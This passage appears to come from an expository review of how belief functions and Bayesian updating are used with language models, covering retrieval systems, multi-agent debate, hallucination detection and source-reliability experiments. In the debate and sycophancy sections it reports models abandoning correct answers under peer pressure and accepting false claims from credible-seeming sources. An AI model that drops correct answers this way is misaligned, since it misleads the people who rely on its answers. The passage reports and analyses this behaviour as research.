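A language model scored the responses, and people checked 200 of them. The model's figures for the new system were 33.1% and 52.5%. Hossain and colleagues used the human check to correct those two figures but not those for the competing systems. Both corrections made the new system look slightly worse, so they don't explain its advantage.

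It is less clear that the belief functions explain this result. The system instructs its language model to describe disagreements, and the second measure rewards doing so. Removing the choice between three responses raised the hallucination rate to 54.1%, worse than Corrective RAG's. Using Dempster's rule gave 45.6%, and moving all the conflict to the frame gave 35.2%, almost the same as the default. Raising both thresholds should make the system answer more freely, but it lowered the rate further, to 32.1%, which is hard to explain.

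None of the rival methods or modified versions used Bayes' rule to combine the passages. The experiment therefore supports warning a language model that its sources conflict, but it can't show that belief functions detect conflict better than probabilities would.

The system treats its five passages as equally reliable and independent, although web pages often copy one another. The evidence score measures how clearly a passage supports an answer, and a fabricated page can support one as clearly as a genuine page. Hossain and colleagues leave source credibility to future work. Accounting for it could change the response even in the simple example. If the second passage came from a site with a reliability of 0.5, discounting would cut its mass from 0.8 to 0.4 and the uncommitted mass after combination from 0.42 to 0.31. The system would then give the first passage's answer directly.

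### Does the uncommitted mass measure ignorance?

Hossain and colleagues took their formula for masses from evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018. An evidential image classifier outputs an evidence score for each label, where an ordinary one outputs a probability. The scores define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible label probabilities. If an image is unfamiliar, its scores should be low, leaving most of the mass on the frame.

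Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, doubt that training produces this result. They studied classification, regression and count data, and found that the training goal may not have a unique solution and that training may not reach one. They conclude that the resulting measure of ignorance is relative, not absolute.

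A network that sees a single label for each picture can learn which probabilities to give, but it learns little about how much evidence it should claim to have behind them. A coin toss presents a similar difficulty. One person knows that the coin is fair, while another has no idea of its bias and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so the result of that toss cannot favour one person's state of knowledge over the other's.

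A relative measure may be good enough for picking out the pictures a network has the least evidence about, but it is less reliable for fixed thresholds such as 0.35 and 0.65. In the formula above, a passage with a score of 8 for one answer leaves 0.20 uncommitted if there are two candidates and 0.38 if there are five. The passage is no vaguer with five candidates, but it alone would move the system from giving a direct answer to describing disagreement.

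*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the approach to continuous quantities, such as the distance to objects in a photograph. It also responds to an earlier, related charge that the approach confuses ignorance with randomness in the data. Its estimates of randomness closely matched those of a standard method in scenes with mirror reflections and poor lighting. The paper also reports well-calibrated uncertainty on several benchmarks and robustness to unfamiliar images. These results are useful, but the match with the standard method concerns randomness, the part of uncertainty that labels do reveal. Good performance on unfamiliar images shows that the ignorance score can be a helpful warning, which Jürgens and colleagues could accept without treating the score as an amount of ignorance.

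Hossain and colleagues avoid the training problem by prompting an existing language model for the scores. On 100 annotated passages, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking of the evidence. This suggests that the model ranks passages sensibly, but it does not show that a score of 8 should become a mass of 0.8.

### A comparison with probabilities

*INFOGATHERER*, the system that allows masses on pairs of answers, provides the comparison that EvidentialRAG lacks. It starts with an incomplete legal or medical question and can ask the user for more facts. A language model converts passages from textbooks or legal sources into masses that connect possible answers to facts about the case, such as whether a patient has a fever.

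The program chooses the follow-up question that should narrow the larger sets the most. Once little mass remains on those sets, it asks questions that help decide between the remaining answers. It stops when one answer has a pignistic probability of at least 0.85, and gives up after 15 turns.

The researchers also built a Bayesian version that extracts probabilities from the same documents. If the text gives no basis for a probability, this version spreads the probability evenly. The table shows how often each version found the correct answer.

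| Subject | Language model | Belief functions | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | gpt-5-nano | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| Law | Qwen3 32B | 64.3% | 57.9% |
| Medicine | gpt-5-nano | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| Medicine | Qwen3 32B | 68.1% | 64.2% |

Belief functions did better in all four comparisons and needed slightly fewer questions, but the margins are modest. The legal test had 211 cases, so the gap with gpt-5-nano is about 11 cases. Spreading probability evenly is also a weak way for a Bayesian to handle missing information. She could instead look for base rates, or keep a range of probabilities and ask about whatever widened it most. The experiment shows that masses can work better than hastily invented probabilities, which is close to what Shafer claimed for them.

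The choice of documents mattered at least as much in medicine. When gpt-5-nano wrote its own reference text instead of using the retrieved textbooks, the belief-function version's success rate rose from 69.3% to 74.6%.

The program combines passages as if they were independent, even when they come from the same collection. It leaves mass on the frame if a passage is vague, hedged or contradictory, so its caution reflects the passage's wording, not how often the textbook has been right. In the test, another language model played the user and had a list of true facts about the case, so no witness was drunk, careless or lying.

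### Agreement between models

Language models can also act as sources for one another. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, receive one another's answers and then answer again. A model in the minority often changes a correct answer just because the others gave a different one. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses belief functions in DEAR, a system designed to prevent this.

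DEAR scores how similar each pair of models' conclusions and reasoning are, from 0 to 1. It turns these scores into masses with the same formula as EvidentialRAG, with the other models in place of the answers. One trained program uses the masses to decide which models should read each other's work. Another combines the masses of the connected models with Dempster's rule, then adjusts how varied their next responses are.

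When three models agree completely, each has a similarity of 1 to each of the other two. Each model's mass function assigns 1/5 to each of the other two models and leaves 3/5 uncommitted. Because no model's mass function assigns mass to the model itself, combining two of these functions gives a conflict of 0.12 despite the complete agreement. The masses represent which other models a model resembles, not degrees of belief in an answer to the question.

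DEAR still performed well. In tests with the language model Qwen3-8B, it averaged 72.3% accuracy on four sets of mathematical problems, versus 65.3% for ordinary debate, and used about a third as much text. On four sets of other questions it averaged 73.7%, versus 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for a simple majority vote. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues replaced Dempster's rule with averaging, but it usually fell further when they removed the program that selects which models to consult. They did not try a Bayesian combination.

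The debaters in the Qwen3-8B tests were far from independent, because they were copies of one model with different assigned personalities and, after the first round, had read one another's work. DEAR also has no figure for any debater's reliability. The two trained programs were trained on whether the group's final answer was correct, so they may have learned which patterns of agreement to trust.

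### Conflict inside a model

Researchers have also used belief functions to detect errors within a single vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. In *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look at the model's last layer, which scores each possible next word, or piece of a word, by adding up contributions from many internal features.

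They use an idea of Denœux's and treat each contribution as a witness. A positive contribution of size w gives a mass of 1 − e⁻ʷ to that word, and a negative one gives the same mass to all the other words together. The uncommitted mass is e⁻ʷ, so combining two contributions on the same side by Dempster's rule adds their sizes.

Suppose the contributions for a word and those against it each add up to 1.6. Each side has a mass of 0.8, and the conflict is 0.64. If no feature counts for or against the word, the conflict is 0. The word's total score is zero in both cases, so the model could give it the same probability even though the conflict differs.

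The many ways to divide a total score among the features give different amounts of conflict. Huang and colleagues choose the division that keeps the individual contributions as small as possible.

Researchers tested whether high conflict predicted wrong answers about pictures. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conflict had a higher AUROC than the other warning scores computed inside the model, by 4%, 10% and 7% on three models.

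A follow-up by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, added a measure of ignorance based on how little evidence there is against each word. Averaged over four models and four kinds of failure, conflict scored 0.812 and ignorance 0.783, compared with 0.707 for the best existing method. Ignorance did best on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, scoring 0.948. On hallucinations, conflict averaged 0.761, slightly above the 0.742 of a standard entropy measure, and ignorance did much better than conflict on one of the four models.

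The "witnesses" here are features of one network that learned together, so they are not independent. Their weights come from the network's training, not from a record of how often each feature was right. This may not matter for a warning score, which can be judged by how well it detects errors. But detecting errors well is no reason to read a conflict of 0.64 as a probability, or to think that the method has solved the problem of combining reports. The researchers did not compare it with full Bayesian methods, which they think require too much computation for models of this size.

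### How language models weigh sources

EvidentialRAG and INFOGATHERER both rely on a language model's reading of the evidence. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models weigh sources unaided. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news site had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The experiment used 132 sites for which reliability ratings had been published, and had nearly 670,000 trials.

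The models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. When two sites made the same claim, a model revised its answer more for the more reliable site about 51% or 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. The size of the revision correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and only 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models in the sample were better at resisting false figures but no better at taking a site's reliability into account.

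Part of the problem was that the models didn't make full use of their own reliability ratings. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site first, their ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41), but the size of their revisions had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. A program that took a model's ratings and weighed the testimony separately, by discounting or by Bayes' rule, might therefore do better than the model alone. Telling the models to reason as Bayesians made them more sensitive to reliability, but it also made them change their answers too much and abandon correct ones.

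These numbers don't directly measure how far the models depart from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who is sure of the answer should ignore both sites, and a wildly wrong figure should lower her trust in whichever site published it. A news site's general rating may also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on old survey data. Still, the models moved away from the truth in 30.3% of trials, including 8.2% in which they gave up a correct answer, and towards it in 21.3%.

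Other experiments found that source labels had large effects. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models changed their answers much more in response to suggestions attributed to human experts than to those attributed to friends or other language models. The suggestions were no better than chance on average, so the expert label helped when a suggestion happened to be right and hurt when it was wrong. Trusting the experts more could still be rational, because the models had no way of knowing that the suggestions were this unreliable.

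*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with false claims, which models accepted far more often from an apparently credible outside source than from the user. This suggests that some of what people call flattery of the user is a general tendency to treat any statement in the prompt as evidence.

A Bayesian should discount an unreliable source at the start and drop its claim as contrary evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested both steps by telling models how often a coin lands heads and then showing them tosses. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source but did not drop its figure. Qwen3-32B did both. The weight it gave the unreliable source's figure fell from 0.82 at first to 0.45 after 16 tosses, while the weight it gave a reliable source's figure fell from 0.99 to 0.83.

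Some models also gave new evidence too much weight when they continued a sequence of tosses. After 64 tosses, another 16 should account for 16/80, or 0.20, of the estimate. The weight was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

### When the prompt supplies the numbers

The strongest recent models can do the Bayesian calculation almost perfectly if they are given the inputs. Shao and colleagues, whose figures for overlapping reports appeared earlier, gave four models the prior, the reliability of each report and the correlation between reports from the same source. Each problem had two sources, with three reports from each. The table shows the weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports.

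| Model | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian answer | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Haiku gave overlapping reports too much weight, and Luna stayed too close to the prior. Both are smaller models, and Shao and colleagues ran them with reasoning settings turned off, so the table does not separate the effects of size and reasoning.

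The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which is comparable to being off by about 0.21 in probability. Haiku also got worse when the reports were independent, but it improved when they were copies. Luna improved with independent reports, even though it usually didn't follow the instruction. Telling a model not to double count can therefore make it less accurate if it was already counting correctly.

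Opus and Sol may not weigh web pages this well, because search results don't come with a stated reliability of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.3. Ashkinaze and colleagues required their models to recall how reliable a site was and decide on their own to use that knowledge. They also tested older models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap better models have closed.

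*What Counts as Evidence?* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a source's history and independence. It shows that models that recognise these cues do not necessarily act on them, which is some evidence that the missing step is using the information.

### Training models to update

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any training as assistants. The larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. Several groups have tried to teach this skill directly, including Qiu, Sha and colleagues in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Shao and colleagues train models towards the Bayesian answer for reports that have passed from one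 source to another. The models receive each report's history, so they do not have to work out who copied whom.

The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points to a limit on this kind of training. A model can learn to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio and still have a poor estimate of either. Suppose it estimates that a fraudulent site is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true. Under Bayes' rule, it should then multiply the odds on each of the site's claims by nine. A belief-function program using the same mistaken estimate would give each claim a belief of up to 0.9.
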